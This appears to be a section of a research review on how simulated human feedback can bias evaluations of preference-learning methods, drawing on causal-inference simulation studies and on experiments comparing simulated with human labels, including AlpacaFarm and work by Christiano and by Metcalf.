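A feedback simulator replaces people's answers with a function of the text and drops whatever that function couldn't predict. What remains may be easier to learn than people's actual preferences, and scoring a method with the same simulator won't penalize it for failing to learn the part that was dropped. Splitting the data into training and test sets doesn't solve this, because the simulator simplifies the test items in the same way. Only answers that people gave directly can reveal what the simulator left out.

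### A shared judge

Many experiments use the same simulator to label the training data, choose among saved versions of the model and compute the final win rate, so a model that copies the simulator's mistakes has an advantage at every stage. The table shows two invented learners. For each, the total gain in simulated reward over the reference model is the sum of a part that people would also value and a part that comes from the simulator's mistakes.

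| | Gain people value | Gain from simulator's mistakes | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner X | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 62% |
| Learner Y | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73% | 69% |

Suppose the simulator ranks method X first but people rank method Y first. Testing on new prompts would not reveal this disagreement if the simulator made the same mistakes there. X might still be the better optimiser, and might win if it were trained on people's answers, but the simulated score can't show whether that is true.

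Choosing the saved version with the highest score adds a smaller bias. In the earlier example of exact probabilities on 1,000 prompts, the standard error of a win rate was about 0.6 percentage points. If a team saves 20 equally good versions with independent errors of that size, the highest-scoring one will score about 1.2 points too high on average. Scoring it again on fresh prompts removes this bias, but a version that happens to suit the judge will keep that advantage.

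A better design uses one simulator for labels, another for selection and a third for the final score, each fitted to different people's answers. The test of SignCert-PO partly did this by adding a judge from another model family, which reduced the method's lead. Separate simulators can still share errors, so at least some of the final scores should come from people.

### A shared pretrained base

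Two reward models may agree because they started from the same language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes a way to detect this. The researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then used word lists from psychology to describe the values behind the highest and lowest scores. Models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the original language models gave to words. When they trained their own reward models on both bases, controlling the source and quantity of preference data, the inherited biases reappeared and were durable.

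If a simulator and a learner both start from Gemma, the learner already has the right answer wherever people's answers didn't overwrite Gemma's values in the simulator. Preferences then seem to take fewer questions to learn than they do. The effect on comparisons between methods is less certain, since all the methods usually start from the same model and get the same advantage. The ranking is at risk mainly when one method relies more than the others on what it inherits, for example by using the base model's internal features to estimate its own uncertainty.

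To separate these possibilities, a team could use the same human answers to build one simulator on Llama and one on Gemma, then test learners built on each base against both simulators. If a method wins only when its base matches the simulator's, the result is circular. If all methods need fewer labels when the bases match, the ranking may be sound, but the label counts are too low.

### A simulator that suits the method

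Even with separate data, judges and base models, researchers still decide what kind of person to simulate, and the warning from causal inference about unintentionally favouring one's own method also applies. If their method estimates individual tastes, they will naturally think of simulated users with clear, stable tastes. If they develop the method over many runs against one simulator, they may adapt it to that simulator without noticing.

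Keith and colleagues recommend a competition in which one group generates the data and other groups test their methods on it without access to the generating process. They cite the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Competition as a model. Lionheart similarly suggests blind trials, because researchers who know the right answer are tempted to adjust smoothing levels and stopping rules until the image looks right. He also asks researchers to publish the cases where their algorithm fails, and says his own work contains examples of these faults.

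A single team can at least change the simulator. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) first used a reward model that always preferred the higher-scoring response, then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, as the judge. With the new judge, the results for two existing active exploration methods reversed. APL learned quickly at first but ended behind ordinary online training, while XPO ended ahead of it. The paper's own method, SEA, still performed best.

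The conclusion about SEA is stronger because it held under both simulators. A reader who saw results from only one simulator would have misjudged how much APL and XPO depend on it. The experiment doesn't explain the reversal, because the new judge had different preferences and also answered less consistently. A third simulator, using a reward model with random answers, would have helped to separate these two effects.

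### Efficient Exploration at Scale

The Google DeepMind study that reported a tenfold reduction in labels has several of these links. Asghari and colleagues started all four of their algorithms from the same nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The baseline, offline RLHF, collects every choice on responses from the starting model, fits a reward model and then trains the policy. A periodic version repeats this process with new responses every 400 batches of 64 choices. An online version updates the reward model and the policy after every batch.

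The best algorithm, information-directed exploration, extends the online version. It attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicts every choice separately. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the algorithm requests feedback on the pair for which these predictions vary most. For a prompt to classify a comment as positive or negative, for example, the least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

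The Gemini-based simulator that supplied the labels and the win rates was also used for selection. Asghari and colleagues saved the offline policy every 160 batches and kept the version with the highest simulated win rate on a set of 1,000 prompts. They selected versions in much the same way for periodic training, but describe no such step for the online algorithms. If anything, this selection favours the baseline, so it can't explain the tenfold gain. They also used these prompts to choose settings, and kept another 1,000 for the final scores. The separate set guards against choosing a policy that did well only by chance on the first prompts, but the same simulator scores both sets.

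They expect the results to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the learners. This is a good answer to the simplest form of the inverse crime. If a nine-billion-parameter simulator had labelled data for a learner of the same design, the learner could in principle have reproduced it exactly. With the larger simulator, every algorithm has to work with an imperfect approximation. Lionheart sets a similar minimum standard for imaging researchers, who should generate data on a much finer grid than the solver's, and one that is not a simple subdivision of it.

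A larger simulator still gives each response one reward and draws a choice from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the learner's reward model uses the same formula to interpret that choice. Such a simulator has no lapses, cyclic preferences or readers with different tastes. This matters more for information-directed exploration than for the baseline, because information-directed exploration chooses its own questions, and if the formula is wrong, which questions it chose affects what the learner concludes. Asghari and colleagues also report that the methods they tried without a reward model were not competitive. The shared formula may have influenced this result, because fitting a reward model may be an unusually good strategy when a reward model also simulates the human.

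The simulator's size also does not show that its complexity resembles that of people. The description of the simulator gives no figure for its accuracy or calibration on held-out human choices. An earlier study, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), reports accuracy for a similar design, in which a reward model built on Gemini Pro simulated feedback for a learner based on the smaller Gemini Nano. The simulator matched 75.5% of held-out human choices about helpfulness and 74.8% of those about harmlessness. The remaining quarter includes both human inconsistency that no simulator could predict and simulator error that a learner would be rewarded for copying. The study also notes that its simulator represents a pool of raters, not any one of them. Its learner and simulator both came from the Gemini family, so they were more likely to share inherited values than models from the separate Gemma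 and Gemini families. Because Google developed both families, a simulator from another developer would make a cleaner test.

One part of the evidence doesn't depend on the judge. Asghari and colleagues include a multiple-choice problem about walking speed that the offline policy gets wrong and the information-directed policy gets right. Anyone can check that the correct answer is 50 km. They chose the example to illustrate the gain, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Their prompts include mathematics and coding, however, and scoring all the prompts with checkable answers would give a partly independent measure. Asking people to compare the finished policies would also give one. At five minutes each, 1,000 comparisons would take about 83 hours, which is little compared with the time people would need to produce the 200,000 labels in a full run. These comparisons would test the final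 scores but not whether the algorithm learns as quickly from human labels.

The projected thousandfold gain at a million labels needs further assumptions. Asghari and colleagues fitted each algorithm's win rate after n choices with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants. The curve rises towards 100%. With 10% random answers, win rates stop at 95%, so the curve could not hold indefinitely with people who lapse that often. The projection also extends the baseline from 200,000 choices to a billion, 5,000 times as far as the experiment went. A gain of ten at 20,000 choices and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new algorithm as for the baseline. If the ratio were 1.8, the projected gain at a million would be about 230.

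The tenfold gain is strong evidence that the new algorithm learns faster from a large, consistent Bradley-Terry judge. The four algorithms would plausibly rank the same with human feedback, since they all shared the judge, the formula and the starting model, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

### Matched simulations followed by tests with people

Two studies used simulators that matched their learners almost completely, then repeated the comparison with human participants. Their results show what a matched simulation can contribute and where it goes wrong.

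#### Regret and partial return

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines how people choose between two short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. The paper instead proposes that people judge clips by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available decisions. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because nothing bad has happened yet, while regret favours the second. Both models use the logistic formula to turn the difference between clips into the probability that a person prefers one over the other.

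In the simulation, each model learned from preferences it had generated itself, a deliberate inverse crime. Across 100 versions of a small delivery game, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every dataset size, with and without noise. Knox and colleagues accurately describe the simulation as a test of how well each model would do if people's preferences followed it perfectly. The results show that regret-based preferences would be more informative, but not whether people have such preferences.

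To answer it, they taught people to play the game and asked them to compare pairs of three-move clips. After screening, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured fit by the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each choice, so lower is better. The regret model scored 0.57, the partial-return model 0.62 and guessing 0.69. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 56%, 54% and 50%, so regret fits better but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal behaviour more often when there were few preferences. With larger sets, rewards learned with either model always did.

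The human data also showed where the favoured model was wrong. A more flexible model, which fitted a separate weight to each component of regret, scored 0.55. It weighted the value of the starting position about half as heavily as the rewards collected during the clip, whereas regret weights them equally and partial return ignores the starting position. A simulator built on regret could not have produced this correction. Allowing for a constant share of random answers, as in the lapse example, didn't improve the fit of any model. That is weak evidence against lapses in general, because screening had removed 93 of the original 143 participants for misunderstanding the game or preferring to hit a sheep.

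Knox and colleagues also used simulation to help the rival model, partial return. With the first round of human data, it led to behaviour worse than random. They studied its failures on synthetic preferences and concluded that the clips gave it too little information about whether an extra move was good or bad. They then collected a second round of human comparisons to supply that information, and partial return did much better. Wirgin describes the same benefit, that a matched model can reveal which measurements are missing. The second round also makes the final comparison more convincing, because the researchers chose some of the questions to suit the method they expected to lose.

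#### Preferences in words

In *From Weights to Words*, the study in which people correct statements about their own preferences, the simulator and learner match more closely. A language model proposes ten dimensions for a subject, such as privacy and efficiency for moral dilemmas or humour and suspense for films. The learner then describes each person by ten weights. The baseline uses ten random directions in the same numerical representation of the text.

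Each simulated participant's choices depend on only two or three of the ten dimensions that the language model generated, and they follow the choice formula built into the learner. The ten dimensions therefore cover every simulated preference and are almost guaranteed to outperform random directions. Real participants may care about things that those dimensions leave out.

The table shows accuracy gains in percentage points. The first row for each subject compares the proposed dimensions with random directions. The other rows show the further gain when participants keep or remove each statement about their preferences, or choose a new level for it. The last column uses settings the researchers tuned on other participants.

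| Subject and comparison | Simulated | People, same settings | People, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas: proposed dimensions | +6.5 | +7.3 | +8.1 |
| Dilemmas: keep or remove | +3.7 | +1.8 | +4.5 |
| Dilemmas: choose a level | +5.7 | +1.1 | +2.3 |
| Films: proposed dimensions | +9.6 | +4.6 | +6.8 |
| Films: keep or remove | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Films: choose a level | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.6 |

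The proposed dimensions helped real people in both subjects, and all four gains were statistically significant. This is the study's most useful result, because the simulation was almost certain to show a gain. The simulation was less reliable on finer points. The simulated benefit was larger for films than for dilemmas, but the benefit to people was larger for dilemmas. For dilemmas, choosing a level worked better in simulation than keeping or removing statements, but it worked worse with people. With the same settings, three of the four human gains from feedback were not significant.

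Part of the mismatch is due to chance, because the simulation used only 50 participants per condition. The comparison between proposed and random dimensions doesn't involve feedback, so it should come out the same in all three simulated conditions, but for dilemmas the gains were 6.5, 5.4 and 2.2 points. Simulating thousands of participants would have taken little compute and removed most of this variation, but not the differences that come from how real people give feedback.

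The human experiment also measured which description of their tastes participants preferred, something the simulated participants could not express. For films, keeping or removing statements did not make predictions more accurate, but participants clearly preferred the resulting description to the one based on their choices alone.

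## Can a simulation fitted to the data tell which method is best?

The two studies that repeated a matched simulation with people could compare simulated and human results in only a few conditions. Statisticians and economists have tested the same step more often, using methods that estimate the effect of a treatment. Suppose a government wants to know how much a training programme raised its participants' earnings. Nobody can observe what participants would have earned without the training, and people who join such programmes often differ from those who don't in background characteristics (covariates) such as age, education and past earnings. Some estimators adjust for covariates with a regression, some match each participant to similar non-participants, and others give more weight to non-participants who resemble participants. To choose an estimator, researchers often simulate data based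 on their own dataset, with a known treatment effect, and pick the estimator whose estimates are closest to that effect.

### Two designs and the condition for success

Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński (2019), in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?*, examined two versions of this approach, which economists call an empirical Monte Carlo study.

In the placebo design, the researcher resamples people who did not take part in the training, keeping their real covariates and earnings. The researcher then uses a model fitted to the original data to label some of them as participants, so that people who resemble the real participants are more likely to be labelled. None of them received the training, so the true effect is zero.

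In the structured design, the researcher fits a chain of formulas to the data, such as one for the share of participants who are married and one for the distribution of earnings given marriage and participation. These formulas imply a known effect, and the researcher draws new people from them, so even the covariates are artificial.

An estimator's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Bias is the average error over many samples, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter. Advani and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two estimators, a simulation is guaranteed to pick the better one only if it reproduces both biases and ranks the two variances correctly.

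An invented example shows how a simulation can fail. A weighting estimator has no bias and a variance of 9. A regression has a variance of 4, but it assumes that training helps everyone equally. This assumption is false and gives the regression a bias of 3. The mean squared errors are 9 for weighting and 3² + 4 = 13 for the regression, so weighting is better. In a placebo simulation, the training has no effect on anyone, so the regression's assumption is true and its bias disappears. Its error falls to 4, while the error for weighting is still 9. With four times as much data, the real errors would be 2.25 for weighting and 10 for the regression, but the regression would still have the lower error in the simulation.

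The simulation's ranking is correct for the simulated world, but the true effects in that world differ from the real ones. The structured design has the same problem if its formulas assume equal effects. When Advani and colleagues generated artificial data with unequal effects, the placebo design picked the better estimator in 2.3% of samples and the structured design in 0.2%, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random.

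### A test where the right answer is known

The National Supported Work Demonstration, a US programme of the 1970s, gave work experience to disadvantaged people chosen at random from eligible applicants. Comparing them with the applicants who were not chosen therefore gives a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect, an extra $1,794 in earnings. Advani and colleagues combined 185 participants with 7,660 people from a national survey and treated the combined group as a population. They drew 1,000 samples from it, each with 100 participants and 1,900 others, and applied seven estimators to every sample to measure how well each one actually performed. They then ran both designs 1,000 times on each sample and recorded which estimator came out best.

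They repeated the test twice to rule out other explanations. The $1,794 is itself an estimate, so in one repeat they replaced the participants with applicants the programme had randomly turned away, for whom the true effect is exactly zero. In the other, they filled in each person's missing outcome from similar people and assigned treatment so that the covariates accounted for all relevant differences between the groups.

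The table shows how much worse the chosen estimator was than the best one, on average, scaled so that choosing at random scores 100. The bootstrap is a simpler procedure that resamples the original data and reapplies each estimator. It measures errors from the original estimate, so it captures scatter well but can miss a bias in that estimate.

| Test | Criterion | Placebo | Structured | Bootstrap |
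|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Absolute bias | 259 | 318 | 85 |
| Participants | Mean squared error | 13 | 12 | 6 |
| Applicants turned away | Absolute bias | 159 | 219 | 55 |
| Applicants turned away | Mean squared error | 24 | 34 | 18 |
| Filled-in outcomes | Absolute bias | 114 | 128 | 186 |
| Filled-in outcomes | Mean squared error | 38 | 13 | 40 |

Both designs were worse than random at finding the estimator with the least bias, although only slightly in the last test. In the first test, the best estimator had a bias of $16. The estimators that the placebo and structured designs selected had about $490 and $600 more than that, compared with $190 more for random choice. The simulated rankings were partly backwards, with a Kendall's tau of −0.21 and −0.37. (Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.)

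Both designs did much better on mean squared error, with tau between 0.55 and 0.74. Differences in variance largely determined the ranking on that measure, and the simulations reproduced variances well. The bootstrap did better still in the first two tests. In the third, it roughly matched the placebo design but did clearly worse than the structured one.

Advani and colleagues advise researchers to apply several estimators and compare the results. They also suggest using simulation differently, by varying features such as sample size or uneven noise to see which ones affect each estimator. They studied one programme and seven estimators, so their results show that choosing an estimator by simulation can fail badly with real data, but not how often it does.

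### Methods that resemble the simulator

Some methods can represent a simulator's formula more easily than others. Curth and van der Schaar (2021), in *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, showed this on a standard benchmark with real covariates from 747 premature infants and simulated outcomes. A neural network had beaten the causal forest, a method that averages many decision trees, by a wide margin. In the benchmark's formulas, untreated outcomes followed an exponential curve and treated outcomes a straight line, so the treatment effect, which is the difference between them, was complicated. Curth and van der Schaar added the exponential curve to the treated outcomes too, which made the treatment effect a simple weighted sum of the covariates. The causal forest then performed best throughout, although the infants and their covariates were the same.

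On a second benchmark, forests beat neural networks. The benchmark's designers had converted 27 counts into yes-or-no variables before generating the outcomes, and decision trees make such splits naturally. When the networks received the converted variables, their accuracy improved substantially, while the forests' accuracy didn't change.

The designers of these benchmarks wrote the formulas by hand, but fitting a model to data doesn't remove the problem. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, compared ten estimators, half built on linear regression and half on boosted decision trees. They scored each one against a new model, fitted to separate data, that stood in for the unknown true treatment effect. When this procedure missed the best estimator, it tended to choose one of the same type as the stand-in, whether linear or tree-based. They call this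 congeniality bias. The bias was weaker when the scoring combined the fitted model with people's observed outcomes.

### More favourable evidence

Parikh, Varjao and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Causal Inference Methods*, had more success with Credence, a neural network that generates artificial people resembling those in a dataset. The user sets the treatment effect and the amount of bias from hidden differences between the groups. On two artificial problems, Credence reproduced the true ranking of estimators when these settings broadly matched the truth. On data from the same work programme, with a different survey as the comparison group, it largely reproduced the real ranking except for variance, whereas Advani and colleagues had found that simulations captured variance but not bias. However, the estimators' real biases were very similar in Parikh and colleagues' data, so agreement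 on the ranking is weak evidence. *Synth-Validation* (2017) reports that using a fitted simulation to choose an estimator for each dataset beat using the single best estimator for all of them, but the datasets used in place of real ones were also simulated.

The broadest comparison, *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026), is less encouraging. It tested 19 estimators on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. None of the three estimators with the best average ranks on the semi-simulated data, judged against the known truth, was among the leaders on the real data. A closer comparison in the paper used nearly 14 million advertising records, keeping the covariates and treatments the same and using either real or simulated outcomes. Of six estimators, the best in the simulation tied for second on the real outcomes, and one that had tied for second in the simulation came first.

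Simulation doesn't explain all of this mismatch. Individual treatment effects can't be observed in real data, so Panagopoulos had to judge estimators on real data by other measures, such as how well they identify the people who benefit most. These measures agreed only modestly even with each other, with an average tau of 0.36 on the semi-simulated data. The advertising comparison changed both the outcomes and the measure, so it can't separate their effects. Also, 100 of the 112 semi-simulated datasets are versions of the premature-infant benchmark.

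### Plasmode simulation and its pitfalls

In biostatistics, a plasmode simulation resamples covariates from real people and generates their outcomes from a model, often one fitted to the same data. Like semi-synthetic evaluation of preference learning, it preserves the correlations in real data. *Simulation study to evaluate when Plasmode simulation is superior to parametric simulation* (2023) explains that a simulation built entirely from formulas would be best if researchers knew the true formulas, but that plasmode simulation should do better when the formulas they use are far from the truth.

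*Statistical Plasmode Simulations* (Schreck, Saadati and colleagues, 2023) recommends a nine-step procedure. Researchers should first state the question and the methods they will compare, define the population, and find a sample that represents it. They then choose a resampling scheme, resample the covariates, choose a model for the outcomes and use it to generate them. Finally, they compare the artificial outcomes with the real ones and report every choice. Schreck and colleagues found that earlier studies rarely justified these choices. For example, four studies that used the same dataset of 49,653 people drew samples of 1,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 30,000.

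Schreck and colleagues mainly warn that the outcome model gives an advantage to the method most like it. If only a few covariates affect the simulated outcome, methods that look for a few strong effects will do well. In their own example, they compared two methods that spread small effects over 5,000 genes. They generated the outcomes with a third kind of model, which gave an effect to only 232 genes, so that neither method would have an obvious advantage. They also found that the simulated outcomes had about the right average but a narrower range than the real ones. A reward model could similarly underestimate people's strongest preferences.

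#### When keeping more of the data real makes the test less fair

In *A cautionary note for plasmode simulation studies in the setting of causal inference*, Shaw, Gruber and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of handling treatment. The Sample Treatment framework copies each person's covariates and the treatment they received. The Generate Treatment framework copies only the covariates and draws a new treatment from a fitted model. In both, a separate model then generates the outcome.

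Under Sample Treatment, which seems more realistic, a given person receives the same treatment every time they appear. Many estimators rely on the propensity score, the probability that someone with certain covariates receives the treatment, and need it to be above 0 and below 1. Sample Treatment breaks this condition even if it held in the original population. The table shows each estimator's bias as a percentage of the true effect in a simulation with 10,000 people and a rare outcome.

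| Estimator | Sample Treatment | Generate Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity-score weighting | 9.4% | −0.1% |
| Propensity-score matching | 8.5% | −0.1% |
| Correctly specified outcome regression | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A researcher who used only Sample Treatment would wrongly conclude that weighting and matching were faulty. Larger samples don't solve the problem, because the false bias shrinks no faster than the random error. The false bias also appeared when Shaw and colleagues simulated a randomised trial. The difference between the two approaches was smaller in a simulation based on real health records, where weighting had a bias of 1.2% under Sample Treatment and −0.2% under Generate Treatment. Shaw and colleagues recommend Generate Treatment, with flexible models for the treatment and the outcome.

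#### A software fault that hid bad adjustment

In *When bad adjustment looks good*, Karim (2026) audited version 0.1.0 of Plasmode, a package for the statistical language R. One of its functions sorted the data by treatment before sampling people but looked up their treatment probabilities in the unsorted data, so almost everyone received someone else's probability. In an artificial dataset of 4,000 people, only one row was still in its original position after sorting.

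The fault nearly erased the relationship between covariates and treatment that the estimators were supposed to correct for. Karim measured how well the original propensity score separated treated from untreated people in the simulated data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.503 with the fault and 0.841 after a one-line repair. The true effect was zero, and after the repair, two estimators deliberately given only half the covariates were off by 10 to 11 percentage points, while correctly specified versions were off by less than one. With the fault, all of them appeared nearly unbiased because there was almost nothing left to adjust for.

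The repaired function had another fault. It generated outcomes from the treatment each person had really received, but gave the researcher a different, simulated treatment to analyse. A test with a true effect of zero can't reveal this, but when Karim added a treatment effect, it showed up on the real treatment and was almost absent from the simulated one.

The package gave no warning of either fault. Karim recommends measuring the intended relationships directly in the simulated data, and rerunning the simulation with the input rows in a different order, which should make no material difference. Other researchers have used the package in published studies, but Karim did not check whether they used the faulty function.

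### How a smooth simulator can reverse a ranking

A fitted truth can mislead researchers about preference learning in the same way. Suppose people read summaries on their phones and like those over 60 words much less, because they don't fit on the screen. A team tests two learners. The smooth learner fits a reward that changes gradually with length, so it needs few comparisons. The flexible learner estimates a separate reward for each narrow range of lengths, so it needs more comparisons but can capture a sudden drop.

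The team fits a smooth reward curve to real readers' choices and uses it as the simulator. The curve spreads the drop at the 60-word limit over perhaps 45 to 75 words, so summaries of 58 and 62 words get nearly the same simulated reward. The simulator may still pass a calibration check, since its errors can average out. The smooth learner can fit the simulated rewards exactly, but it would always be wrong about real readers near the limit.

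The table gives invented mean squared errors for the learned rewards. With n comparisons, random error contributes 60/n for the smooth learner and 300/n for the flexible one. When the comparisons come from people, the smooth learner's wrong assumption adds 0.10 to its error.

| Comparisons | Smooth learner, simulated reader | Smooth learner, people | Flexible learner, either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.120 | 0.220 | 0.600 |
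| 3,000 | 0.020 | 0.120 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.106 | 0.030 |

In the simulation, the smooth learner always needs a fifth as many comparisons as the flexible one to reach the same error. With people, reaching an error of 0.15 takes 1,200 comparisons with the smooth learner and 2,000 with the flexible one, so the saving is much smaller. Above 2,400 comparisons, the flexible learner is better. No number of comparisons is enough for the smooth learner to reach an error of 0.10.

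The smooth learner benefits because it and the simulator both assume gradual change. This can happen even when their formulas differ, unlike in the inverse crime, where the formulas are the same. If people's liking actually falls gradually, a simulator made of decision trees could cause the opposite mistake by adding sudden drops that only the flexible learner could capture.

### What carries over to preference learning

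Mean squared error always splits into bias and variance, for learned rewards as much as for treatment effects, so a simulator that hides one learner's bias can reverse the ranking. Congeniality bias should also affect preference learning, since it is a form of the circularity described earlier. Software faults can affect any simulation. For example, if a preference simulator looked up rewards for the wrong responses, its answers would have little to do with the texts, and good and bad learners would score about the same.

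These effects would have to be measured separately in preference learning. Advani and colleagues' worse-than-random result depends on their data and estimators, and simulations could do better or worse here. Economists can never observe the same person's outcome both with and without a treatment, but preference researchers can ask people about almost any pair of texts and check the simulator's answers. Many preference experiments also measure how quickly random error falls as labels accumulate, and the economists' simulations reproduced variance best. On the other hand, training a policy on a learned reward favors responses that the reward overrates, so bias may matter more than it does in an average over a fixed group of people. AlpacaFarm reports a high rank correlation between simulated and human results, but its simulator consists of prompted language models, so this doesn't settle the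 question for fitted reward models.

A direct test could follow Advani and colleagues' design. Researchers would treat a very large set of human comparisons as the population and draw many small samples from it. They would train the competing learners on each sample and rank them by their accuracy on the remaining human answers. They would then fit a simulator to the same sample and rank the learners again using the simulator's answers. They would record how often the two rankings had the same top learner and, when the top learners differed, how much less accurate the simulator's was on the remaining human answers. They would compare these results with choosing a learner at random and choosing one by a bootstrap of the human answers.

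## Do results obtained with simulated feedback hold when people give the feedback?

A result can transfer from simulated to human feedback in some respects and not in others. A simulation may rank learning methods correctly but exaggerate how much the best one helps. It may also predict the gain from a little training but not the point at which more training does harm. The most direct test is to run the same methods with both simulated and human feedback.

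Knox and colleagues and *From Weights to Words* did this with simulators that matched their learners almost completely. Five other studies allow a similar comparison. None of them fitted a simulator to people's answers, so they are not semi-synthetic evaluations in the strict sense. Two took the answers from the true reward of a game or simulated robot, and three prompted a language model to answer in place of a person. Their results still matter for fitted reward models, which may answer too consistently, as a true reward does, and may make systematic errors, as a prompted model does.

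### When the simulator is the true reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. The tasks have little to do with text, but the study is an early example of running one method with both human and simulated feedback. Each task had a reward function, such as a game score, that the learner could not see. In the human version, contractors read a short description of the task and picked the better clip. In the simulated version, a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

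On eight robot tasks, the team compared a learner trained on 700 human answers with learners trained on 350, 700 or 1,400 simulated ones. Depending on the task, human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. If random mistakes were the only difference, half the efficiency would mean that people picked the wrong clip about 15% of the time, by the earlier formula for randomly flipped labels.

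Human answers also differed from simulated ones in ways other than mistakes. With a four-legged robot called Ant, human answers worked significantly better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car, which guided the learner before it could pass one. In Qbert, the learner never got past the first level with human answers, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers worked as well as 5,500 simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 simulated ones.

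These figures are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five runs, and a member of the team supplied the human answers for two of the robot tasks. The team had also removed the penalty for large torques from the robots' true reward, which brought it closer to something a person could judge, because people can't see torque in a video.

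The study also doesn't show whether simulation ranks methods correctly. Christiano and colleagues ran their main method with both kinds of feedback but tested variations on it only with simulated answers. In some of the simulated tasks, asking about the clips on which an ensemble disagreed most worked worse than asking about randomly chosen ones. They did not check whether the same happens with people.

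In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) examined more closely when true-reward labels are a good substitute for human ones. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, the learner chose pairs of clips and 50 people judged each pair. The learner then trained on the majority answers to 100 pairs. Altogether, about 2,000 people gave about 280,000 answers. The table shows average performance over ten runs, scaled so that 1 is the performance of a learner trained directly on the true reward.

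| Stage of training | Source of labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Until the last round of labels | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Until the last round of labels | True reward | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | True reward | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Human and simulated labels gave almost the same results while labels were arriving. The results diverged after the last round of labelling, when the learner trained for another 310,000 steps without new labels. Metcalf and colleagues think people were less able to guide the learner once its behaviour was close to the goal, so the rewards learned from their answers didn't generalise well to good performances.

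Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because the same reward function produced the simulated labels and scored the policies. That function did not always measure what people had in mind. The policy that people trained to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, yet it scored 0.80 in the later stage.

#### Why the labels did not have to match

In the first round, the learner knew nothing about the three tasks, so people and the reward function judged the same clips. Metcalf and colleagues used this round to compare the two sets of labels directly.

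| Task | Human majority matches the true reward | Score with human labels | Score with simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The labels matched least often for running, where the two policies performed most alike. One likely reason is that a mismatch hardly changes the reward the learner infers when one clip is only slightly better than the other.

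Ties also lower the matching rate. The simulator never called a pair equal in this round, so every human tie counted as a mismatch. But ties are useful to the learner, which treats them as a 50% chance that either clip is preferred. This pulls the clips' estimated rewards together, whereas a forced choice pushes them apart however small the true difference is. Metcalf and colleagues credit these ties for the better early results with human labels.

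Agreement among people was no better as a guide to useful labels. Training on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, instead of a random 100, lowered the learner's score from 0.87 to 0.56 for walking and from 0.66 to 0.55 for standing, but raised it slightly for running, from 1.01 to 1.08.

This study also tested only one learning method, so it cannot show how different methods rank. The majority answer of 50 people is much less noisy than the single answer per pair in most preference datasets.

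### Do methods keep their order?

Dubois and colleagues designed AlpacaFarm to answer this question for language models. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions with example answers. The model wrote two responses to each of another 10,000 instructions, and crowdworkers picked the better response in each pair for a total of $3,000. The researchers had chosen the 16 of 34 applicants whose answers agreed with their own more than 70% of the time, so the group was fairly uniform.

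The simulator is a pool of 13 annotators, each a language model with a prompt. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, all from OpenAI. The prompts differ in format and in the worked examples they include, and two ask the model to prefer long or short responses. When the simulator labels training data, it flips 25% of the answers. The same pool scores the finished models without flipping any answers.

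Four methods learned from both human and simulated comparisons:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the policy to earn higher rewards from a reward model.
- Best-of-1,024 sampling uses the reward model to choose among 1,024 responses.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the policy on responses chosen by best-of-n sampling.
- Binary FeedME fine-tunes the policy on the preferred response in each pair, without a reward model.

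The table shows win rates against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated feedback, and people judged the models trained on human feedback. For the other systems, only the judges differ between the two columns. Most standard errors are between 1.4 and 1.8 points.

| System | Learned from the comparisons | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
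| GPT-4 | No | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | No | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | Yes | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1,024 | Yes | 45.0% | 50.7% |
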